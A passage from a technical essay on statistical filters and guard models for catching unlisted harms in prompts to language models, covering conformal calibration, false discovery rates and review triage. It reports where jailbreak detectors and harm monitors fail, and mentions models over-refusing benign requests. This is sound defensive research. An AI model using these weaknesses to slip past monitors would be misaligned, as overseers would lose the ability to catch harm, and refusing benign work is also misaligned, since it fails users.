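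Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that detection stays at 60% with a much stricter threshold. In the earlier bell-curve example, detection fell from 70% to 33% when the error level went from 5% to 1%. A threshold based on 16,700 examples would also depend on the single least typical one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains how much the false-flag rate varies from one calibration set to another. The spread is about 1/√(nα) times the target rate, where n is the number of calibration examples and α is the target rate. With 16,700 examples, the spread is as large as the target itself. Cutting it to a tenth of the target would take about 1.7 million examples.

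The flags are still useful for discovery. Ghost messages make up one in 10,000 prompts but one in 168 flags, so a random sample of 500 flags has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Without the filter, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 random prompts for the same chance.

### Controlling the share of false flags

An error level limits the share of benign prompts that the filter flags. A review team may care more about the share of flagged prompts that are benign. The false discovery rate is the expected value of that share, counting a batch with no flags as zero.

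Bates and colleagues control it by combining conformal p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method from 1995. The procedure works as follows for a batch of m inputs and a target rate q.

1. Calculate each input's p-value against benign calibration examples.
2. Rank the inputs from the lowest p-value to the highest.
3. Find the largest rank r at which the p-value is no greater than qr/m.
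4. Flag the inputs with ranks 1 to r.

The cut-off makes sense because a fraction t of benign inputs should have p-values of t or less. With a cut-off of qr/m, a batch of m inputs should produce at most about qr false flags, which is a fraction q of the r flags.

Here is an invented batch of ten prompts, with 99 calibration examples and a target of 20%.

| Rank | p-value | Cut-off (0.02 × rank) |
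|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The other four p-values are above 0.4. Rank 4 is the last to meet its cut-off, so the procedure flags four prompts, while a fixed error level of 5% would flag three. The procedure flags the fourth prompt only because the first three have low p-values. If those three had been ordinary, with p-values above 0.2, the fourth prompt's p-value of 0.07 would have ranked first and missed the cut-off of 0.02, so the procedure would not have flagged it.

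All the p-values in a batch rely on the same calibration examples, so they are not independent, which makes some statistical tests fail. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid, but their theorem applies to inputs compared with a single reference class. A filter with several known categories could validly test whether a single input is known by using the input's largest p-value, but the theorem does not cover a batch of such tests.

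The guarantee also holds only on average over possible batches and calibration sets, so the share of flags that are false can be well above the target in a single batch. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share instead of its average.

### Learning the score from the batch

Bates and colleagues train their score on typical examples only. AdaDetect, which Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, also learns from the unlabelled batch, like BCOPS. It splits the benign examples into two parts, mixes the second part with the batch, and trains a classifier to tell this mixture from the first part. It then ranks each batch input's classifier score against the scores of the second part, and uses Benjamini–Hochberg to choose which inputs to flag. Because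 training treats the second part and the batch alike, benign inputs in both remain exchangeable, and the false discovery rate guarantee holds no matter how poor the classifier is.

Marandon and colleagues tested this on batches of 1,000 inputs, 100 of them novel, with a target of 10%. On credit card transactions, AdaDetect with random forests found 85% of the novel inputs, compared with 39% for the best method trained only on typical ones. On handwritten digits, AdaDetect with a neural network found 93%, compared with 3% for a neural network trained only on typical digits. On mammography data, the best result was only 48%.

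One input in ten was novel in all of these tests. The theory behind AdaDetect's detection rate excludes cases where novelties are too sparse, and BCOPS has the same limitation when it tries to learn a new harm from a handful of messages. A newer method, from *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also uses the unlabelled batch. It looks for inputs that are unusual in their context, such as a transaction that is common in general but odd for one group of customers. Comparing each input mainly with others in a similar context leaves fewer useful calibration examples, so the method adds inputs from the batch, weighted to allow for any novelties among them. The paper proves that the false discovery rate stays within its target as long as the mix of contexts has not changed.

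### When almost nothing is new

A procedure that never flags anything has a false discovery rate of zero, and Benjamini–Hochberg often ends up doing just that when new harms are rare. Because no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1), the procedure can flag r inputs only if

1/(n + 1) ≤ qr/m

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, consider a batch of 1,000 inputs with 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 10%. The procedure has to flag at least ten inputs or none. If the batch contains ten anomalies and the score separates them perfectly, the procedure finds them all. If it contains five, the average detection rate is 3.1% even with perfect separation, because the procedure can't flag anything unless several ordinary inputs happen to look just as extreme.

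If 60 ghost messages among the million prompts score lower than every benign calibration example, a target of 50% needs about 16,700 benign examples, as before, and a target of 10% needs about 150,000. Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets, not just on average. The adjustment multiplies the smallest possible p-value by about 4.6, so a target of 10% needs roughly 750,000 examples.

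Using smaller batches reduces the number of benign examples needed, but most flags can then be false. If an operator splits the million prompts into 1,000 batches of 1,000, a 10% target for the false discovery rate requires only about 10,000 benign examples to make a single flag possible. About 900 of those batches contain no ghost message, so any flag in them is false. The target permits such flags in a tenth of these batches, for a total of at least 90 false flags. If the filter still catches 60 ghost messages, at most 40% of its flags are right, even though the false discovery rate is within its 10% target for every batch. This can happen because the guarantee averages over batches, and most batches have no flags and count as zero.

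### Detectors at thresholds an operator could use

Two studies from late 2026 measured how existing detectors perform when false alarms have to be rare. Both used known kinds of harm, which should be easier to detect than new ones.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activations or gradients, and a fifth that measures how improbable the text is, on four models and 12 families of attack. They used 200 examples from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set thresholds that would flag 5% of Dolly prompts. At these thresholds, one detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of benign prompts from real users, depending on the model. The small calibration set was not the main cause, because thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts gave lower false alarm rates.

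Setting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false alarm rate back to about 5%, but it also lowered detection. On Llama 2, average detection across the 12 families fell from 96.5% to 57%. With false alarms held to 1%, the best average detection rate for any of the four internal detectors on any model was 41.6%. If 100 in a million prompts were attacks, even a detector with that rate would raise about 240 false alarms for each attack it caught.

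AUROC was a poor guide to detection at strict thresholds. MTK had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962 on Llama 3, but caught 17.4% of attacks there at the 1% setting. This can happen when attack scores bunch just below the threshold, as they did for one attack family on Llama 2. MTK caught 11% of those attacks when it flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%. Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that, in general, two anomaly detectors with equal AUROC can differ in detection by tens of percentage points at a strict threshold, because only the most extreme scores matter there.

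In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared harm monitors with the refusals of the models they monitor. They collected 1,712 harmful requests that sounded harmless, for example because they came with a respectable argument, and 536 harmless requests that sounded harmful. Across 15 models, the typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests. To make detection rates directly comparable, Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused.

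| Detector | Harmful requests caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |

Latent Guard scores a request by comparing the model's activations with those for known harmful and harmless requests. On ordinary test prompts, monitors of this kind separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998, so rewording the prompts causes most of their errors.

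Just before the reply, the activations largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so the 44% is less of an improvement on refusal than it appears. Some of the improvement also comes from the study's use of set phrases to count refusals. In an audit of 135 harmful requests that this search had counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a monitor that reads these activations cannot catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer. A chatbot would probably show no reluctance to write a ghost message, so the monitor would have nothing to detect.

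### What a flag should trigger

With 0.6% of flags right, the choice of response matters as much as the choice of detector.

| Response | If the prompt is benign | If it is a new harm |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A user loses a legitimate answer | The filter stops it |
| Answer cautiously | A user gets an extra question or a less complete answer | Some of it gets through |
| Hold for review | A user waits and a reviewer spends time | The reviewer stops it, if they recognise it |
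| Answer and log | The operator keeps a private message for longer | It gets through, but leaves evidence |

Blocking every flagged prompt would mean refusing about 167 benign requests for each ghost message stopped. That would make sense only if one ghost message did more harm than 167 wrongful refusals, which might be true of instructions for a weapon but is hard to argue for a distressing letter. If half the flags were right, blocking would mean refusing one benign request for each ghost message stopped.

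An error does less harm when the system responds with a cautious answer, such as a follow-up question, instead of a refusal. If a follow-up question annoys a user a fiftieth as much as a refusal does, 167 unnecessary questions cause about as much annoyance as three refusals. Asking "Who is this message for?" can also reveal whether the user wants a private keepsake or a letter to the widow, if the user answers truthfully.

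Review is the most expensive response per flag, but an operator can limit the cost by logging every flag and sending only a sample to reviewers. At least part of that sample should be random, because a queue of only the lowest p-values might fill with corrupted text, rare languages, or deliberately strange messages from someone trying to flood it. Reviewing only the lowest p-values would use reviewers' time better if new harms were the strangest inputs.

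The error rate that matters also depends on how operators respond, because they act on some prediction sets and not on others. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A set containing both "healthy" and "sick" sends the patient for more tests, while a set with only one of them settles the diagnosis. Errors are concentrated among the sets that settle something, because a set containing every label can't be wrong. Suppose a filter's sets miss the true label 5% of the time and 80% of them contain every label. All the misses are then in the other 20%, so a quarter of those sets are wrong. The paper's method limits the expected error rate among the sets an operator acts on. Its guarantee doesn't cover new harms, because it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution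 as the calibration data.

### From flags to a new category

A reviewer who finds three odd letters to widows in a sample of 500 flags has only a suspicion of a new harm type. To define a category, somebody has to find more examples, decide what they have in common and choose whether to prohibit it.

Language models can help with the grouping. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, studied advertisements for illegal goods and services on Twitter and in search results. They gave a small language model, Mistral 7B, one text at a time and asked it to name, in its own words, the illegal activity being promoted. They then gave a language model the full list of names and asked it to group them by underlying activity, then name and summarise each group.

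The model found more new categories when the first prompt didn't list the known ones. When the prompt listed them and allowed the model to propose others, the model produced 197 different names, which led to two coherent new groups. Without the list, it produced 2,909 names and eight new categories, including usury, illegal immigration and software piracy. Human labellers may also need to propose names without being given a list.

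Ordinary clustering did worse. When Wu, Guo and Mi grouped the texts by their embeddings, one cluster combined hacking, counterfeit goods and fraud, and another combined surrogacy, gambling and pornography. If a review team relied on embeddings alone, its ghost messages might end up in a large cluster of condolence letters.

The evidence for the two-step method is encouraging but limited. Wu, Guo and Mi judged the new categories by reading them, and did not measure how many texts each one captured or how many categories the method missed. The prompt also presented every text as promoting something illegal. In a queue where 99.4% of the flags are benign, a model with that instruction might invent offences for harmless messages, so the prompt should include the option to answer that nothing is wrong. Usury and piracy were familiar crimes missing from the list, and a harm that nobody has named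 may be harder for a model to describe.

The same study tested whether the model could recognise an illegal category with no examples of it in the prompt. With 64 examples from benign texts and the other categories, it caught 88% of fraud, compared with 94% when the prompt included some fraud. The figures for surrogacy were 76% and 99%. But the model also wrongly labelled about 16% of benign texts as illegal, even with benign examples in the prompt. At that rate, a filter would wrongly flag 160,000 of every million benign prompts. Wu, Guo and Mi recommend using the method to find candidate texts for experts to check and label, then training faster classifiers on those labelled texts.

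Once the reviewers have a description, they should search all recent traffic for matches, including prompts that the filter labelled benign. The 60 flagged ghost messages are the ones that look least like ordinary requests. If the developer calibrated the new category on those alone, its coverage guarantee would not extend to the 40 that the filter missed, because the two groups are not exchangeable. Any ghost messages found among the benign training and calibration examples also have to move to the new category.

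The guarantee becomes meaningful only gradually, as examples accumulate. This table applies Bates and colleagues' formula for false-flag rates to the new category, at an error level of 5%. The last column shows how many flags reviewers would have to read if all the examples came from the original queue, which has one ghost message in 168 flags.

| Calibration examples | Miss rate that one calibration set in 20 would exceed | Flags to read |
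|---|---|---|
| 19 | 14.6% | 3,200 |
| 99 | 9.0% | 16,600 |
| 399 | 6.9% | 66,900 |
| 1,999 | 5.8% | 335,000 |

About 100 examples therefore give a rough guarantee, and several hundred give a fairly good one. The developer needs more examples to train the score, because the calibration set must stay separate. A targeted search would find examples much faster than the queue, but it is more likely to find messages that resemble those already found, so its results are a biased sample too.

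The new category should stay out of the prediction sets until it has at least 19 calibration examples. With fewer, it would be included in every set, so no set would be empty. In the meantime, reviewers can handle ghost messages with a written rule or a simple search.

Adding a category can also change how well a filter detects the others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts modelled on one attack family. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the target family from 44% to 32% and average detection of the others from 47% to under 10%. Density-level regions avoid this interference because each depends only on its own category's examples. But a new region still covers inputs that used to get the empty set,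 so if the next new harm resembles a "ghost message", it may be labelled as one.

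## Other ways to catch unseen harms, and how they compare

A set-valued classifier flags an input because it is unfamiliar, whether or not it is harmful. Other methods look for harm directly. A classifier can learn what harmful requests have in common, a language model can apply a written policy, and a guard model can learn to label a request as harmful but outside its listed categories.

### Learning what harms have in common

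Unlike T3, which learns only from safe text, a filter trained on many harms may learn something general about harmful requests that could help it recognise a harm outside its list. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) tested this in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* with LEG, a small classifier that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and highlights the words behind the decision. They removed four randomly chosen topics from its WildGuardMix training data, then tested it on those topics.

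| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 with the topic held out | Implied share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97%, then 100% |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% both times |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82%, then 80% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77%, then 45% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that each topic's test prompts are all harmful. False alarms are then impossible, and F1 equals 2R/(1 + R), where R is the share caught. Islam and Surdeanu call the 62.2% for copyright an accuracy in their text and an F1 score in their table. If it is an F1 score, LEG caught fewer than half of the copyright prompts. Catching 24 and then 14 out of 31 prompts would give exactly the two copyright scores, so the test may have been very small.

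Three of the four results are impressive, but some held-out topics were closely related to topics in the training data. For instance, when disinformation was removed, the separate WildGuardMix topic "Causing material harm by disseminating misinformation" stayed in training. Copyright had no closely related topic, and a request to reproduce a song's lyrics uses no threatening words. A ghost message is more like the copyright case.

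Islam and Surdeanu do not report how many safe prompts the reduced version flagged. The fully trained versions vary a lot in how often they wrongly flag XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. The largest LEG model wrongly flagged 1.6% of these prompts when trained on WildGuardMix and 22% when trained on another dataset, AEGIS 2.0.

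The results are also much better than in Feng, Srivastava and colleagues' test, where the ordinary filter caught 38.8% of unfamiliar failures on average. That test held out misbehaviour by AI assistants, such as writing insecure code. Such misbehaviour may resemble the harms left in training less than different kinds of harmful request resemble each other.

Research on the inner workings of language models offers indirect support for a general notion of harm. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that a model needs to write harmful answers. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the probability of a harmful answer, then zeroed the weights with the largest estimated effects, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights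 (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks.

Removing the weights the team found using malware requests also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content, even though they had excluded prompts that belonged to both malware and the type of harm being tested. The weights for different types of harm overlapped substantially with each other but had almost no overlap with the weights for a trivia task.

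However, the mechanism is for producing harmful answers, and a filter has to recognise them. Orgad and colleagues found that these abilities are separable, because a model without the weights could still identify a harmful request and explain its risks. The mechanism also seems to depend on what developers have trained a model to refuse. It was easier to separate from other abilities in models with safety training, and removing it made models refuse more harmless questions about finance. If nobody has trained a model to refuse ghost messages, writing one may not use these weights.

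### Giving a model a written policy

A language model can also check each message against a written policy included in its prompt, so changing the policy takes a text edit instead of a new training run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models that label content under a policy the developer supplies and write out their reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for nuanced subjects, risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and cases where explainable labels matter more than speed. A newly discovered harm would often be nuanced and have too few examples to train on.

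Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% for accuracy on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, while GPT-5 scored 43.2%. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that its models can be too slow and need too much computing power to run constantly.

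In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on an image filter they built. They gave it written definitions of eight categories that they describe as absent from its training data: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. Each definition came with four text examples, so nobody had to collect harmful pictures. The version with 8 billion parameters performed about as well as GPT-4o and much better than two specialised guard models. A version with 2 billion parameters kept using its old categories.

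Several of the eight categories had new names but covered harms already in SafeVision's main training set, which had one category for weapons and substance abuse, one for violence, and one for disasters and emergencies. Gambling and cults are better tests of how the filter handles a new harm. The experiment does show that a filter can follow a changed list of categories, which is useful when a platform changes its rules.

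Newer guards accept longer and more varied policies. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained models to check agent transcripts against policies of one to 100 rules. The training used pairs of cases in which changing the policy or the agent's behaviour can change the verdict. The 4-billion-parameter model was right 89.3% of the time on the paper's own test and 71.8% on another benchmark, DynaBench. *SingGuard* (2026) starts with more than 80 types of risk, and operators can narrow them, widen them or add rules when using it. *LPG* (2026) tries to reduce delay by doing much of the reasoning in the model's internal states instead of in written text, which probably leaves reviewers less to read. The benchmark *SafePyramid* (2026) treats following an entirely new policy framework as a separate skill, because a guard might rely on what it learned about safety in training instead of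 the rules it was given.

All of these systems need somebody to write the rule. For ghost messages, it might be "Do not write as a dead person in a message to somebody who has not asked for it." This is easy to write after a widow complains, but nobody would think of it before. A broader rule against messages likely to distress their recipient would cover ghost messages in advance, but it would also cover legitimate messages such as break-up letters, redundancy notices and honest medical news.

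SafeVision partly automates this step during training. GPT-4o examines images the filter has misclassified and extends the policy if they belong to a category the policy does not define. But the process can identify a misclassified image only if the image already has a correct label. If labellers had marked ghost messages as benign and the filter had classified them the same way, a similar process for text would find no error to examine.

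Written policies are therefore most useful once somebody has noticed the harm. A guard model that works from a written policy can start with a one-sentence description of the harm and search old traffic for more cases the same day, whereas a set-valued classifier needs about 100 examples of a new category for even a rough guarantee.

### Training a guard to answer "none of these"

*ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an anomaly option inside a guard model. It is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 87,000 labelled texts, images and combinations of the two. Each training prompt contains a list of harm categories, from which the developers randomly remove some. The model has to pick the right category if it is still listed, or else recognise that it is missing and propose a name for it of about four words.

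Training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. For unsafe content, the model earns 0.5 for correctly judging whether the category is on the list, and up to 0.5 more for choosing the right category or naming the missing one. An embedding model scores the proposed name by its similarity to a set of synonyms for the true category. A similarity of 0.85 to the closest synonym earns at least

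(0.85 − 0.7) / (2 × (1 − 0.7)) = 0.25

so the total would be at least 0.75. Human experts agreed with the ranking of proposed names more than 80% of the time.

In the main test, Yu and colleagues removed half of the categories from seven benchmarks. ProGuard's F1 score for detecting a missing category was between 57 and 68. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini scored between 15 and 57, mostly because they forced unsafe content into one of the remaining categories. Both are old models, so the gap is weak evidence of how current ones would do.

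The F1 scores are also less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. If the missing categories account for half of the unsafe examples, a guard that always answers "none of these" has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 score of 67. ProGuard beat that score on two of the seven benchmarks, by about one point or less. The true share may differ from half, and ProGuard can choose categories when it has the full list. But without separate figures for precision and recall, the test does not show how well ProGuard distinguishes missing categories from listed ones.

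Naming was harder still. ProGuard's names scored between 6 and 33 out of 100 on average, and Gemini did better on two of the seven benchmarks.

ProGuard's original training included text about fraud, and its later training included fraud examples with the category listed. Removing "fraud" from the prompt does not erase what the model learned, so the task is to detect that a familiar harm is missing from a list. For a harm that nobody has described, the model has no comparable training to draw on.

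ProGuard also proposes a category only after it has judged the content unsafe, so a ghost message that it judges safe will pass. A set-valued classifier, by contrast, returns an empty set when it rules out every known class, including "benign", and it can do this without any evidence that the message is harmful.

### Adding a specialist for each new harm

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteGuard, a system that splits harm detection among several small models. A router reads each conversation and sends it to one or more of five experts, which cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The final answer combines all the categories the experts report.

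They tested it on GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine existing collections, relabelled under 15 harm categories. Three language models agreed on the labels of 20,133 conversations. The models disagreed on the other 12,327 (38%), about whether the content was unsafe or which categories it belonged to, and people settled those labels. If a developer calibrated on labels from a single model, many of those labels would probably be wrong.

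About 35% of GuardZoo's unsafe conversations belonged to several categories. If new harms overlapped with known ones that often, the classifier would tend to give about a third of them a known label instead of the empty set.

RouteGuard was only slightly more accurate than the best single model trained on the same data, with an average F1 across categories of 71.0 compared with 70.5. Its lead was larger on conversations from two collections held out of training, where its F1 with all category decisions pooled was 53, compared with 46 for the best single model.

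The stronger argument for the design is that developers can extend it. To add a group of harms, they train one new expert, leave the others unchanged and update the router with a fifth of the data from all groups. When Mo and colleagues introduced the five groups one after another, this method preserved performance better than repeatedly retraining a single model did.

Until the new expert exists, however, RouteGuard treats a new harm as permitted, because it outputs "safe" when the router selects no expert or every expert finds nothing. Like a prediction set, its output is a list of categories that may be empty, but an empty list means "safe" rather than an anomaly. RouteGuard has no expert for benign inputs that could also reject the input.

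### What a safety certificate covers

C-SafeGen does offer a statistical guarantee. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, describe a system that checks a language model's reply with a guard model after each complete statement. If the guard finds the statement too risky, the system goes back and generates it again. The risk of a reply y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = 1 − G(safe | x, y)

where G is the guard's probability that the reply is safe. The developer measures this risk on a calibration set, then calculates an upper limit on the average risk of future replies. If 1,000 calibration replies have an average risk of 0.05, the limit at 95% confidence is about 0.07.

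The certificate covers risk as the guard scores it. If the guard gives a ghost message a 99% probability of being safe, the message counts as a risk of only 0.01, and nothing prompts the system to rewrite it. A guard that gave every message a 100% probability of being safe would produce a nearly perfect certificate. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the guard's quality and coverage, and that new queries or attacks after calibration could compromise it. Conf-Guard avoids part of this problem by calibrating on labels that show whether a jailbreak succeeded.

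An operator could also have people score C-SafeGen's calibration replies. The same formula would then give an upper limit on the average harm as those people judged it, including harms with no category. But a sample of 1,000 would probably contain no example of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 replies, so the operator would still learn almost nothing about that harm from the certificate.

### How the methods compare

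| Method | Guarantee | Evidence on new harms | Cost of use | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-valued classifier | Each known category keeps its label at a chosen rate | Caught 98% of unseen network attacks and 47–72% of unseen digits; apparently untested on held-out harm categories | Low once a score exists, but every category needs calibration examples | Which known categories it ruled out |
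| LEG | None | Caught an implied 45–100% of prompts on four held-out topics | 8 to 15 milliseconds per prompt | Which words affected the decision |
| Policy-reading guard | None | Can apply a new rule once somebody has written it | A language model has to read every input and the policy | Often a written reason tied to a rule |
| ProGuard | None | F1 of 57–68 with half of the categories missing from the prompt | About 52 tokens of reasoning per input | A proposed name, often far from the right one |
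| RouteGuard | None | Outputs "safe" until a new expert exists | A router and the experts it selects | One or more known categories |
| C-SafeGen | A limit on average risk, as the guard scores it | Depends on what the guard recognises | Under 5 seconds per reply | A risk score |

The detection figures come from different tasks with different false-alarm rates, so they can't be used to rank the methods. LEG has the best direct evidence on held-out topics of harmful text. Set-valued classifiers have a better guarantee, but it applies to known categories. A developer could also give most of the other methods the same guarantee by calibrating their scores by rank.

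The methods differ in the kind and quality of explanation they give. LEG's highlighted words do affect its decisions, since detection got worse in every test when Islam and Surdeanu masked the three words it had marked most confidently as unsafe. But highlighting "husband" and "text" in a request for a ghost message would not tell a reviewer what was wrong. A reasoning model could explain that the recipient had not agreed to receive the message, if the prompt mentioned this and the model took it into account. An empty set gives no such explanation, although p-values for each category would show how close each came to being included.

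### Putting a set-valued layer on a guard model

These methods could be combined, because rank calibration works with any fixed score. GLiGuard (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) would be a convenient base. It has 0.3 billion parameters, which is small enough to screen all traffic. It takes the category names as input along with the message, and separately scores 14 harm categories and a benign label. Its average F1 on five prompt benchmarks was 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best of six guards at least 23 times larger.

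All of these scores can be low at once, but the published version of GLiGuard discards that information by returning the highest-scoring category when none reaches 0.5. A developer would have to remove this rule and then build the combined system as follows.

1. **Score each category.** Use GLiGuard's score for each harm. For the benign class, combine its score with a measure of how close the message is to known benign messages. Otherwise, a high benign score might only mean that the guard found no sign of a known harm.
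2. **Add a general harm category.** Train a classifier like LEG on all known harms together, and treat "harmful in some way" as one more label.
3. **Calibrate every label by rank.** Use recent traffic that none of the models trained on.
4. **Send unexplained messages to a reasoning model.** Give it the written policy, ask who might be harmed and how, and allow it to answer that nothing is wrong.

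The remaining labels then determine what happens next.

| Labels that remain | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Benign only | An ordinary request | Answer it |
| A named harm, without benign | A known harm | Apply the rule for that category |
| Benign and any harm label | An ambiguous request | Follow the policy for ambiguous cases |
| General harm only | A harm missing from the list | Send it to the reasoning model, then put it first in the review queue |
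| None | Something unfamiliar | Send it to the reasoning model |

With class-conditional coverage, at most a fraction α of each known category reaches the last two rows. The reasoning model can remove messages from the queue but not add any, so the limit on false flags still holds after its review.

In the earlier example, the filter flagged 60 of 100 ghost messages and about 10,000 benign prompts out of a million prompts. Suppose the reasoning model then keeps 80% of the flagged ghost messages and 2% of the flagged benign prompts. Reviewers would see 48 ghost messages and 200 false alarms, so 19% of the prompts they review would be ghost messages, compared with 0.6% without the reasoning model. If the reasoning model instead read all million prompts with the same error rates, it would find 80 ghost messages but raise about 20,000 false alarms and need about 100 times as many model calls.

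The 2% figure is invented and may be optimistic. In Wu, Guo and Mi's test, Mistral 7B wrongly labelled about 16% of benign texts as illegal. At that rate, reviewers would see 1,600 false alarms, and only 3% of the messages in their queue would be correctly flagged. The benign prompts that get flagged are also the least typical, which may make them harder to judge. The reasoning model might also dismiss most ghost messages, since they are affectionate and break no written rule.

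If an operator uses a guard that reads a written policy to produce the scores, every edit to the policy can change those scores, so the operator would have to recalibrate after each edit. The operator can avoid this by using the reasoning model only for the final step, because its answers do not affect the thresholds.

Nobody seems to have tested this combination on held-out harms. The experiment proposed earlier could include it, along with a general harm classifier and a reasoning model whose policy omits the held-out category. Each method would need a threshold that flags the same share of benign prompts. The reasoning model raises the same difficulty as ProGuard, because deleting fraud from its policy would not remove what it learned about fraud in training. A fairer test would use a harm that first appeared after the developers collected the model's training data, with examples that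 predate any rule against it.
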